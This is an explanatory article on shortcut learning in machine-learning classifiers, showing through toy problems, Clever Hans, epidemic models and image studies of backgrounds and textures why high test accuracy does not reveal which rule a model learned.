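# Why models that perform well on their task can still rely on input mappings their builders did not intend

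## Intended rules, shortcuts and how classifiers are tested

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model performs well on its task by relying on a property of the data other than the one its builders intended. For example, a model might label photographs of cows correctly because it detects grass, then mislabel a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software, and argues that they are symptoms of a single underlying problem. The usual way of checking a trained model does not reveal this problem because of how such models learn and how researchers score them.

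### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. A typical task is to name the digit, from zero to nine, in an image from MNIST, a well-known collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A classifier's decision rule is the function it computes from inputs to outputs, however it works internally. The intended rule is the one its builders want, which for digits depends on the shape of the pen strokes. The builders usually cannot write this rule down, so they train the classifier on examples.

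A model starts training with random values for its internal numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds it examples that people have labelled. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce that distance. After many repetitions, the model gets most of the training examples right. Nothing in this process specifies that the model should use pen strokes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes the same point about a bird classifier, which receives images and labels but no description of what defines each kind of bird. Any property of the input that carries information about the label, called a cue, can therefore help to reduce the loss. Cues include an object's shape, the background behind it, or a particular word in a sentence.

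A model could also drive its training error to zero by memorising the training examples, which would be useless for anything new. To guard against this, practitioners split the labelled data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the part they held back. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what this procedure measures. For a model f, a set of n held-out examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, and a function ℓ that scores each error, the test yields the empirical error:

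R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over all the examples that the same source could produce. The average error on held-out examples is a reliable estimate of it if the model has not learned from those examples, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. This kind of test is called a same-distribution test, or i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed".

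A benchmark is a public version of the same procedure, with a defined problem, a standard split of the data, a metric and a leaderboard. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved. If the three conditions hold, we can infer from that figure that the model will make very few mistakes on new digits from the same source, but we can't infer anything about how it will do on digits from elsewhere.

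Distribution shift occurs when a model is given data produced by a different process from its training data, and it is hard to avoid even when researchers try. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, by imitating the original collection procedure. Models scored about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were produced. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that when models are trained on huge crawls of the web, evaluators do not know what the training data contained. "Same distribution" then has no precise meaning, so distribution shift is easier to study in the classifiers of the 2010s.

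### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem from 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels. Half of the images contained a star, and the other half contained a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. They trained a fully connected neural network, with three layers of 1,024 units each, for five passes through these images. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and also did well on new images with the same layout.

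At least three rules solve this problem. One uses shape. Another counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A third uses location and can ignore shape. It subtracts the number of white pixels in the two moon quarters from the number in the two star quarters and answers "star" if the result is positive. All three rules give the same answers on images with the original layout, so testing on such images cannot distinguish them.

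Geirhos and colleagues then scattered 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons over the whole canvas, and accuracy fell to 51.0%. This is no better than chance, since random guessing on 2,000 images would typically score within about one percentage point of 50%. But a network that consistently classified by location would also score about 50%, because a star placed at random lands in a star quarter about half the time, and a location rule gets only those stars right.

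The scattered images form a shifted test, which means they come from a different process than the training data. In such tests, an unintended cue often no longer predicts the label. Many papers call this an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test.

A second network, trained on the same 4,000 images, scored 100% on the scattered ones. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position and, in this design, averages the results over the whole image. The averaging removes most information about location. The experiment does not establish that this network learned shape, because a rule that counts white pixels would also have scored 100%, since scattering the objects does not change their sizes. Ruling out pixel counting would take a further test with randomised sizes, which Geirhos and colleagues mention.

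### Four nested sets of rules

The toy problem illustrates a taxonomy that Geirhos and colleagues propose for decision rules in general. They start with the set of all possible rules and narrow it three times.

Most rules in the full set do not work. For example, the rule "answer 'star' whenever the image contains a white pixel" labels every moon a star. A much smaller set of rules fits the training data. Some of these fit only by exploiting accidents of the particular examples, and the extreme case is a stored list of training images with their labels. This is overfitting, which a test on held-out data from the same distribution is meant to catch. The rules that also pass this test form a smaller set still, which includes the rules based on location, pixel count and shape. The intended rule is in this set, and it keeps working when the data shift in ways that the builders regard as irrelevant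 to the task.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-distribution test but fails once an unintended cue stops going with the label. Shortcuts differ from overfitting, which can be detected by testing the model on held-out data from the same distribution. People sometimes describe shortcuts as a form of overfitting because in both cases the model has learned something that does not carry over. Collecting more training examples by the same process would not expose a shortcut either, because the new examples would contain the same cue.

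For the stars and moons, the set-up itself fixes which tests each rule would pass:

| Rule | Training images | New images, same layout | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Stored list of training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
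| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The location rule and the pixel count are both shortcuts, yet each passes the test that the other fails. Passing one shifted test therefore shows only that a model does not rely on the cues changed in that test.

### A horse and some rats

This problem first appeared in animal psychology. In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans, owned by the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, drew crowds in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission examined the performances in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported the experiments that explained them. When Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them, the horse was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if nobody present knew it. For addition, Hans got 29 of 31 answers right when the questioner knew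 the numbers and 3 of 31 when nobody did. With large blinders on, he answered correctly 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was certainly out of sight.

Hans's cue was an involuntary head movement by the questioner. Questioners bent slightly forward after posing a problem, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads slightly upward, and he stopped. In ordinary performances the questioner knew the answer, so the jerk came at the right moment, and more performances of the same kind could not have shown whether Hans was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner. Asking questions that nobody present knew the answer to was, in today's terms, a shifted test.

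Pfungst's report also shows that a test that removes a cue only partly can make a shortcut look like the intended ability. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right under conditions meant to exclude help, but it emerged that his keeper was standing by and knew those dates. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in many of those trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped round the edge. He answered correctly in 72% of these doubtful cases. Several observers had counted trials like these as ones in which the horse could not see, and concluded that he needed no visual signs.

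Machine-learning papers often tell a second animal story, about rats that learned to find their way through a maze. The rats seemed to be telling apart subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which surprised the experimenters because rats have poor colour vision. In fact the rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the 2020 paper by three of its authors, places the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Oxford. Geirhos and colleagues give as their source a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins, who told one of them about the experiment in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. They cite no published account and give no numbers. The story works as an illustration, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for Hans.

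### What makes a cue unintended

Whether a rule is "intended" depends on people's purposes. Nothing in the stars-and-moons images marks shape as the right cue and location as the wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues describe the choice of intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder". For someone who wanted to sort the images by layout, the first network would have learned the intended rule and the second would not.

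The choice of shape feels natural because people rely on shape. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, had people learn to recognise objects in a new, artificial setting and found that they concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those features predicted the category better. A network trained only on images and their labels has no information about this human tendency.

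What counts as a "spurious correlation" also depends on purpose. In statistics, the term means a non-causal association, arising by chance or because a third variable drives both. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. Of the 287 papers, in 126 a correlation was spurious because it would not carry over to new data, in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 because using it did harm, and in 53 because a person would not use it. Some papers gave several reasons.

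Bell and Wang also give an example of a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense but not in the practical one. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the link between them spurious, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. The practical sense is more useful for judging a trained model. In this sense, a spurious correlation is an association between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but that nobody should expect to hold everywhere the model is used. This definition covers the quarter of the canvas in which a star appears, but not moonlight as a cue for tides.

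It is hard to define spurious correlations more strictly without still relying on intent. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* starts from a set of input features that are relevant to solving the task "in the intended way", and calls any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set spurious. This definition is precise once somebody has chosen the set, but the set cannot be calculated from the data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tries to do without such a set by requiring that a spurious attribute appear with more than one label in the training data. This would exclude location in the stars and moons example, because location predicts the label perfectly in the training images. The first paper reasonably rejects the requirement on the ground that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether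 it is spurious. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

The 2024 survey distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so even a representative collection of photographs would link the background to the label. By contrast, if all the waterbird pictures carry one photographer's signature, that correlation comes from how people gathered the data. More careful sampling can remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with the background. Whether a classifier should ignore the background depends on the task. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant cue and the bird's own features the spurious one.

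When builders design a shifted test, they must also decide which changes in the data the model should withstand. No rule holds under every change, because any correlation fails in some distribution. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely state in their papers which changes they chose. A phrase such as "natural distribution shift" is too vague, because a cue may still predict the label in photographs from another city but not in photographs from another continent.

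## Why test accuracy does not show which rule a model learned

If a model scores high on test data from the same distribution as its training data, it can only rarely differ on such data from any other accurate rule, including the intended one. But many different rules can meet this condition, and the score does not limit how often they differ on other kinds of data.

### How far two accurate rules can disagree

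Suppose every input has one correct label, and two rules f₁ and f₂ have error rates e₁ and e₂ on the same distribution. Wherever they give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The share of inputs on which they disagree therefore cannot be larger than their error rates added together:

P(f₁(X) ≠ f₂(X)) ≤ e₁ + e₂

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves that if one classifier has the lowest training error rate and another's is at most ε higher, the two disagree on a share of training examples no larger than twice the lowest error rate plus ε. The same argument works for expected error, because it relies only on the fact that two different answers can't both be right.

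Two rules can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. Marx and colleagues describe 100 points with two yes-or-no features, 25 points for each combination, where the correct label is positive if exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four such classifiers each get a different combination wrong, so all of them are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on 50 of the 100 points, the most possible at that accuracy. On COMPAS, a real dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend, a linear classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of the people.

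The bound is much tighter for very accurate models. Two models that each classify digits with 99.9% accuracy can disagree on at most 0.2% of new digits from the same source. But on data from another source, even two rules that always agreed in training can disagree completely. If every star were in a moon quarter and every moon in a star quarter, the location and shape rules from the stars-and-moons problem would disagree on every image.

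### When the most accurate rule uses the background

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a classifier for photographs of cows and camels, where most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. Some made-up figures show what the best rule for such data would be. Suppose the two animals are equally common. The shape visible in the photograph points to the right animal 90% of the time, because some animals are partly hidden, and the background does so 95% of the time. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, so that for either animal, a misleading shape makes a misleading background no more or less likely. There are then four kinds of photograph:

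| Shape | Background | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
| right | wrong | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% |
| wrong | right | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% |

The background and shape cues conflict in 14% of the photographs. The background is right in 9.5% of all photographs and shape in 4.5%, a ratio of about two to one, so the most accurate rule follows the background when they conflict. When the cues agree, the rule gives the answer they share. The rule therefore always follows the background and ignores shape, and it scores 95%. Shape affects only how confident a model should be, which is about 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict.

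If the animals appear in front of random backgrounds, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape rule still scores 90%. But on a test drawn from the training distribution, the background rule scores five points higher than the intended shape rule, so a builder who picks the model with the best score will pick the shortcut. This is structural conflict, in which the most accurate rule on the training distribution must use an unintended cue.

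Arjovsky and colleagues used the handwritten digits of MNIST to create a task in which colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second, and only 10% in the test set. A neural network trained in the ordinary way on both training sets scored 87.4% on those sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy in the training conditions would have chosen the network trained on coloured images.

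This result depends on the flipped labels, because without them shape would always predict the label and no rule could do better than one that used shape alone. How often real tasks resemble the experiment depends on where their labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when people label photographs by looking at them, the image usually contains what determined the label, so ordinary training has a good chance of working. They contrast this with predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray. The X-ray may not contain enough information to determine the result, so other cues can improve the score.

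*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tested models that predicted how often one optimisation algorithm would beat another on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values does not change how they search. But it does change many of the measurements the models receive. A model given all the measurements had an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the results, but only 0.23 on stretched problems. A model limited to measurements that stretching does not change had an R² of 0.45 on both. Part of its 0.40 shortfall on ordinary problems came from a poor choice of measurements, since a third model, which used measurements computed from ranks, reached 0.66 on both. So the model with the highest score on ordinary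 problems had the lowest score on stretched ones.

### When several rules tie

Suppose both cues are perfect in training, so every cow has a cow's shape and stands on grass, and every camel has a camel's shape and stands on sand. A rule that gives weight w to shape and 1 − w to the background would score 100% for any value of w. The weight affects the rule's predictions only when the cues conflict, which never happens in the training data or in held-out data from the same source.

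With random backgrounds, shape and background conflict in half of the photographs. A rule that gives shape more weight than background still scores 100%, and one that gives background more weight scores 50%. A rule that weights them equally and breaks ties at random scores 75%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from structural conflict. They define F as the set of all rules that a model could represent, and F* as the set of rules in F whose error on the training distribution is close to the lowest possible. Under structural conflict, F* does not contain the intended rule. A training procedure is underspecified if F* contains many rules that it could return. The intended rule may be one of them, but the procedure can return a different one because their scores are too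 close to distinguish them. Which rule it returns depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is everything in the architecture, data, loss and optimiser that favours one rule over another that fits equally well.

The distinction matters in practice because a builder who insists on shape loses five points of test accuracy with the 90% and 95% cues but none when both cues are perfect. Repeated training should also give different results in the two cases. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if structural conflict were the whole explanation, models trained in the same way should fail in the same way. They found that such models often behave differently from one another outside the training distribution.

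Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define a formal measure of underspecification. It is the fraction of all available models that belong to the largest set whose members all have low error on training and validation data but give different answers on nearly every shifted input. Taken literally, this is too strict, because their tasks have only two labels, so three models can't all give different answers to the same input. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on the measure. They conclude that a builder can't use same-distribution accuracy to tell which model will do best on shifted data unless the builder adds an assumption that connects the two.

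### Forecasting an epidemic from its first days

Underspecification does not require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of epidemics that has only two unknown parameters. The model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days someone stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. We can estimate that difference from case counts in this period, but we can learn almost nothing about β or D separately.

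For example, a transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a day. A rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days also gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The number of infected people doubles about every 2.3 days in both cases, so a forecaster who saw only the first weeks could not tell the two cases apart.

The two epidemics later diverge. Infections peak when each infected person passes the disease to exactly one other on average, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). If almost everyone was susceptible at the start, the equations give the share of the population infected at that moment as

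1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

The product βD is 2.5 in the first epidemic and 4 in the second, so the first peaks at about 23% of the population and the second at about 40%. A hospital planner would need to know which to expect, but both fit the early data equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these same equations, so the model had the right form and only its parameters had to be found. They fitted it to early infections by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. The forecast depended on the starting value of D. Two of their fitted models matched the observed data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, which inform D, and surveys of how often people meet, which inform β.

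### Defining a spurious cue

Tanaka and colleagues offer a formal definition of a spurious cue. They split the input into a core part C and another part Z, and call Z spurious if it carries information about the label Y beyond what C provides during training, but not once the model is in use:

P_train(Y | C, Z) ≠ P_train(Y | C)

P_use(Y | C, Z) = P_use(Y | C)

In technical terms, Z and Y are dependent given C in training and independent given C in use. The background in the first cow-and-camel example meets both conditions. In training, an animal whose shape looks like a cow is a cow 90% of the time. This rises to about 99% on grass and drops to 32% on sand, so the background adds information beyond the shape. In use, where backgrounds are random, the figure is 90% on both grass and sand.

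But the definition does not cover the second example. When both cues predict the label perfectly, shape already determines the label, so the background adds no information. The first condition therefore fails, and the background does not count as spurious, even though a model might rely on it alone. The definition covers structural conflict but not pure underspecification, while the looser, practical definition of a spurious correlation covers both.

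*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* defines a shortcut by what the trained model does. It compares pairs of inputs that have the same shape but different backgrounds with pairs that have the same background but different shapes. The background is a shortcut relative to shape if the model tends to give different answers to two cows because one is on sand, and the same answer to a cow and a camel because both are on grass. This definition works even when shape and background were perfectly matched in training, but applying it then requires new inputs, because no pair in the training data shares one cue and differs in the other.

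### Why more data of the same kind may not help

Under structural conflict, collecting more data by the same process only gives the learner stronger evidence that the shortcut is the more accurate cue. In a sample of 1,000 photographs from the first example, the background, which is the shortcut, is right in about 95 of the conflict cases and shape in about 45. In a million photographs, the ratio is the same, but the numbers are about 95,000 and 45,000. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) includes a proof that, even with unlimited data, a rule that minimises the expected error on one distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail on another.

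More data do not help either if two cues always match in the source of the data, but real cues rarely match perfectly. Suppose shape is always right, and the background is wrong in one photograph out of 10,000. A sample of 1,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing none where the two cues conflict, while a sample of a million would contain about 100. The larger sample would help only through those 100 photographs. They may not be enough, because a rule based on the background is already 99.99% accurate, and a large network might memorise the exceptions.

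*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found evidence that rare cases play this role in practice. Tu and colleagues tested models such as BERT, which learn from a large body of general text before training on a specific task. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Earlier work had found that pretraining made models less dependent on spurious correlations. They traced this to the models' ability to generalise from a few counterexamples in the training data. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

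### What would identify the intended rule

One useful kind of extra information is data from several environments, meaning places, times or conditions in which the cues relate to the label differently. Arjovsky and colleagues show why with a small example. A quantity Y depends on a cause X₁, and in turn affects X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from both cues gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10, the weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. In a second environment where σ² is 20, they are about 0.05 and 0.95. A prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. Within the first environment, using both cues looks far better, with an average squared error of about 0.9 compared with 10 for X₁ alone. Only a comparison between environments shows that the relationship with X₁ is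 stable while the one with X₂ changes. If somebody set X₂ to a million regardless of Y, the two-cue prediction would be off by about 900,000, while the prediction from X₁ alone would not change.

Ordinary training does not use this information, because it pools the data and minimises the average error. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that this exploits every correlation in the mixture without separating robust ones from spurious ones. On the coloured digits, Arjovsky and colleagues instead kept the two training sets apart and penalised the network if the best way of using its internal features differed between them. The network's accuracy was 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the shifted test, where a network trained the ordinary way had scored 17.1%.

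The environments must have different distributions. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because both parts are samples of the same distribution. The original data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but shuffling it to give the training and test sets a similar mix discarded the information about what was stable from one writer to the next.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how much difference is enough in a simplified linear model. If the spurious cues are related to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the intended features. Otherwise, under some further conditions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

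k(d − k) / (m · γ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number that the intended rule uses, m is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the spurious relationship varies between them. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed, and a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of intended features that the method correctly picked out from 20% to 100%. Even then, finding the features may take too much computation. On some of their hardest simulated problems, trying every possible combination of features needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, but exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

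Builders can also supply an assumption. Training on greyscale digits amounts to assuming that colour is irrelevant. This worked because the assumption was true of the task, but the data could not have justified it. Teney and colleagues note that preferring shape to colour or texture makes sense for recognising birds, but the opposite makes sense for traffic signs or for marking out regions in medical images.

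Interventions provide a third kind of information by changing one cue while holding the others fixed. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) explains that observational data, however large the dataset, generally cannot show what such a change would do without causal assumptions. Experiments on the world can be expensive or impossible, but trained models are much easier to experiment on because researchers control their inputs. For example, researchers can paste the same cow onto grass and then onto sand. If the answer changes from "cow" to "camel", the model is using the background, whatever its test score.

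## Image classifiers that use backgrounds, textures and hospital marks

Researchers have run experiments like the pasted-cow experiment on real photographs and medical images. Other studies have shown only that a cue is present in the training data or in the numbers a network computes from an image. That is weaker evidence, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its answers.

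### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) worked with images from camera traps, which are cameras fixed in place in the wild and triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's pictures all have nearly the same background. Each location also has its own mix of species, so the background helps predict which animal is likely to appear.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" (Beery et al., 2018) used 57,868 camera-trap images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and at nine new locations. It mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. More training pictures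 from the same cameras barely helped. In a version of the experiment with cropped pictures, accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

A new location can also bring a different camera, viewing angle and lighting, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the background. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap from 22 percentage points to about 11, which suggests that the surroundings matter. But the network's error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, and the cause could be lighting, camera angle or the bits of background left inside the box.

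### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, vehicle and fish, and changed the backgrounds while keeping the objects the same. Backgrounds predict these classes because people photograph fish and vehicles in different places. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, labelled about 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this accuracy may have come from the size of the removed object, which the edited images could still reveal. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23% on the background-only images.

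These scores show that the cue is present. To test whether ordinary networks use it, Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and made two sets of images, one with each object pasted onto a background from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a random class. Both sets have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the background accounts for the difference in accuracy. Networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones, and networks trained on just the nine classes were 13 to 22 points less accurate.

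Accuracy on the original pictures revealed little about how much ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, relied on backgrounds. The version trained on all of ImageNet labelled 96.2% of those pictures correctly, and the version trained on the nine classes labelled 96.3% correctly. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6.0 percentage points for the ImageNet version and 14.3 for the nine-class version. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer categories or more training data explained the difference, and found that neither explained much of it.

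For about 35% of the original images, a network trained on the nine classes classified the whole picture correctly but misclassified the object when it was placed on a random background. Failures were far more common with deliberately chosen backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class.

The study tested networks from 2020 or earlier. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background changed. Xiao and colleagues add that people use backgrounds too, especially when an object is blurry, so some reliance on them can be reasonable.

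*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds to isolate the object's contribution to recognition. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), Wan, Zhang and colleagues argue that reliance on backgrounds is worse for rare classes, because the few training pictures of a rare class often share one setting. In their example, a network's evidence for "speedboat" lies mostly on the ocean. They trained one network on balanced data and another on data where some classes were rare, then compared heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each answer. The maps agreed closely for common classes and much less for rare ones. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison did not test whether changing the background changed the answer.

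### A cat with elephant skin

Image classifiers can also rely on an object's surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They made pictures whose shape and texture match different categories, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph a tabby cat, but labelled the repainted version an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%.

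They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks in the study had classified correctly. People and networks then chose among the same 16 categories. The table shows how often they chose the shape category or the texture category, leaving out answers that matched neither:

| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
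| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Image classifiers can learn to use texture as a shortcut because texture alone is usually enough to classify ImageNet pictures. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings, the standard network's score fell to 16.4%. Some of that drop may be due to how much the repainted pictures differ from the photographs the network was trained on.

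A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures scored 79.0% on them. In the cat-and-elephant test, it classified by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the network trained on ordinary photographs. Both networks had the same architecture, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion about texture. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, so it covers more area than the shape. The transferred texture also carries colours and fragments of outlines. The people in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

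Instead of making two cues compete, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges fairly sharp. They also removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each viewer scored on the unaltered photographs:

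| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with most of the texture removed, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. Modern training greatly reduced this dependence. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to the human results.

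These findings are compatible with the 2018 ones because a cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the label when two disagree, while a suppression test measures how much accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. A network that used texture whenever it was clear, and shape otherwise, would label every cat with elephant skin an elephant. If someone smoothed the textures away, the network would switch to shape and might lose hardly any accuracy.

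Suppression also has a problem, because some edits do more damage than others. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal, while a nearly identical version of their smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal. The two measures use different scales, but shuffling may have caused the larger loss partly because it is a harsher edit.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

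1 − J(edited) / J(original)

One study compared blurring, which mainly removes texture, with warping, which mainly disrupts shape. It scored each edit's damage, with 0 meaning that the categories remained as easy to separate as before. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape.

But Jiang and colleagues also replaced both of Burgert and colleagues' edits. In their preliminary test, before they matched the damage, blurring reduced the performance of four of the five networks more than warping did. The choice of edits may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blurring also weakens outlines, so it does not test texture alone.

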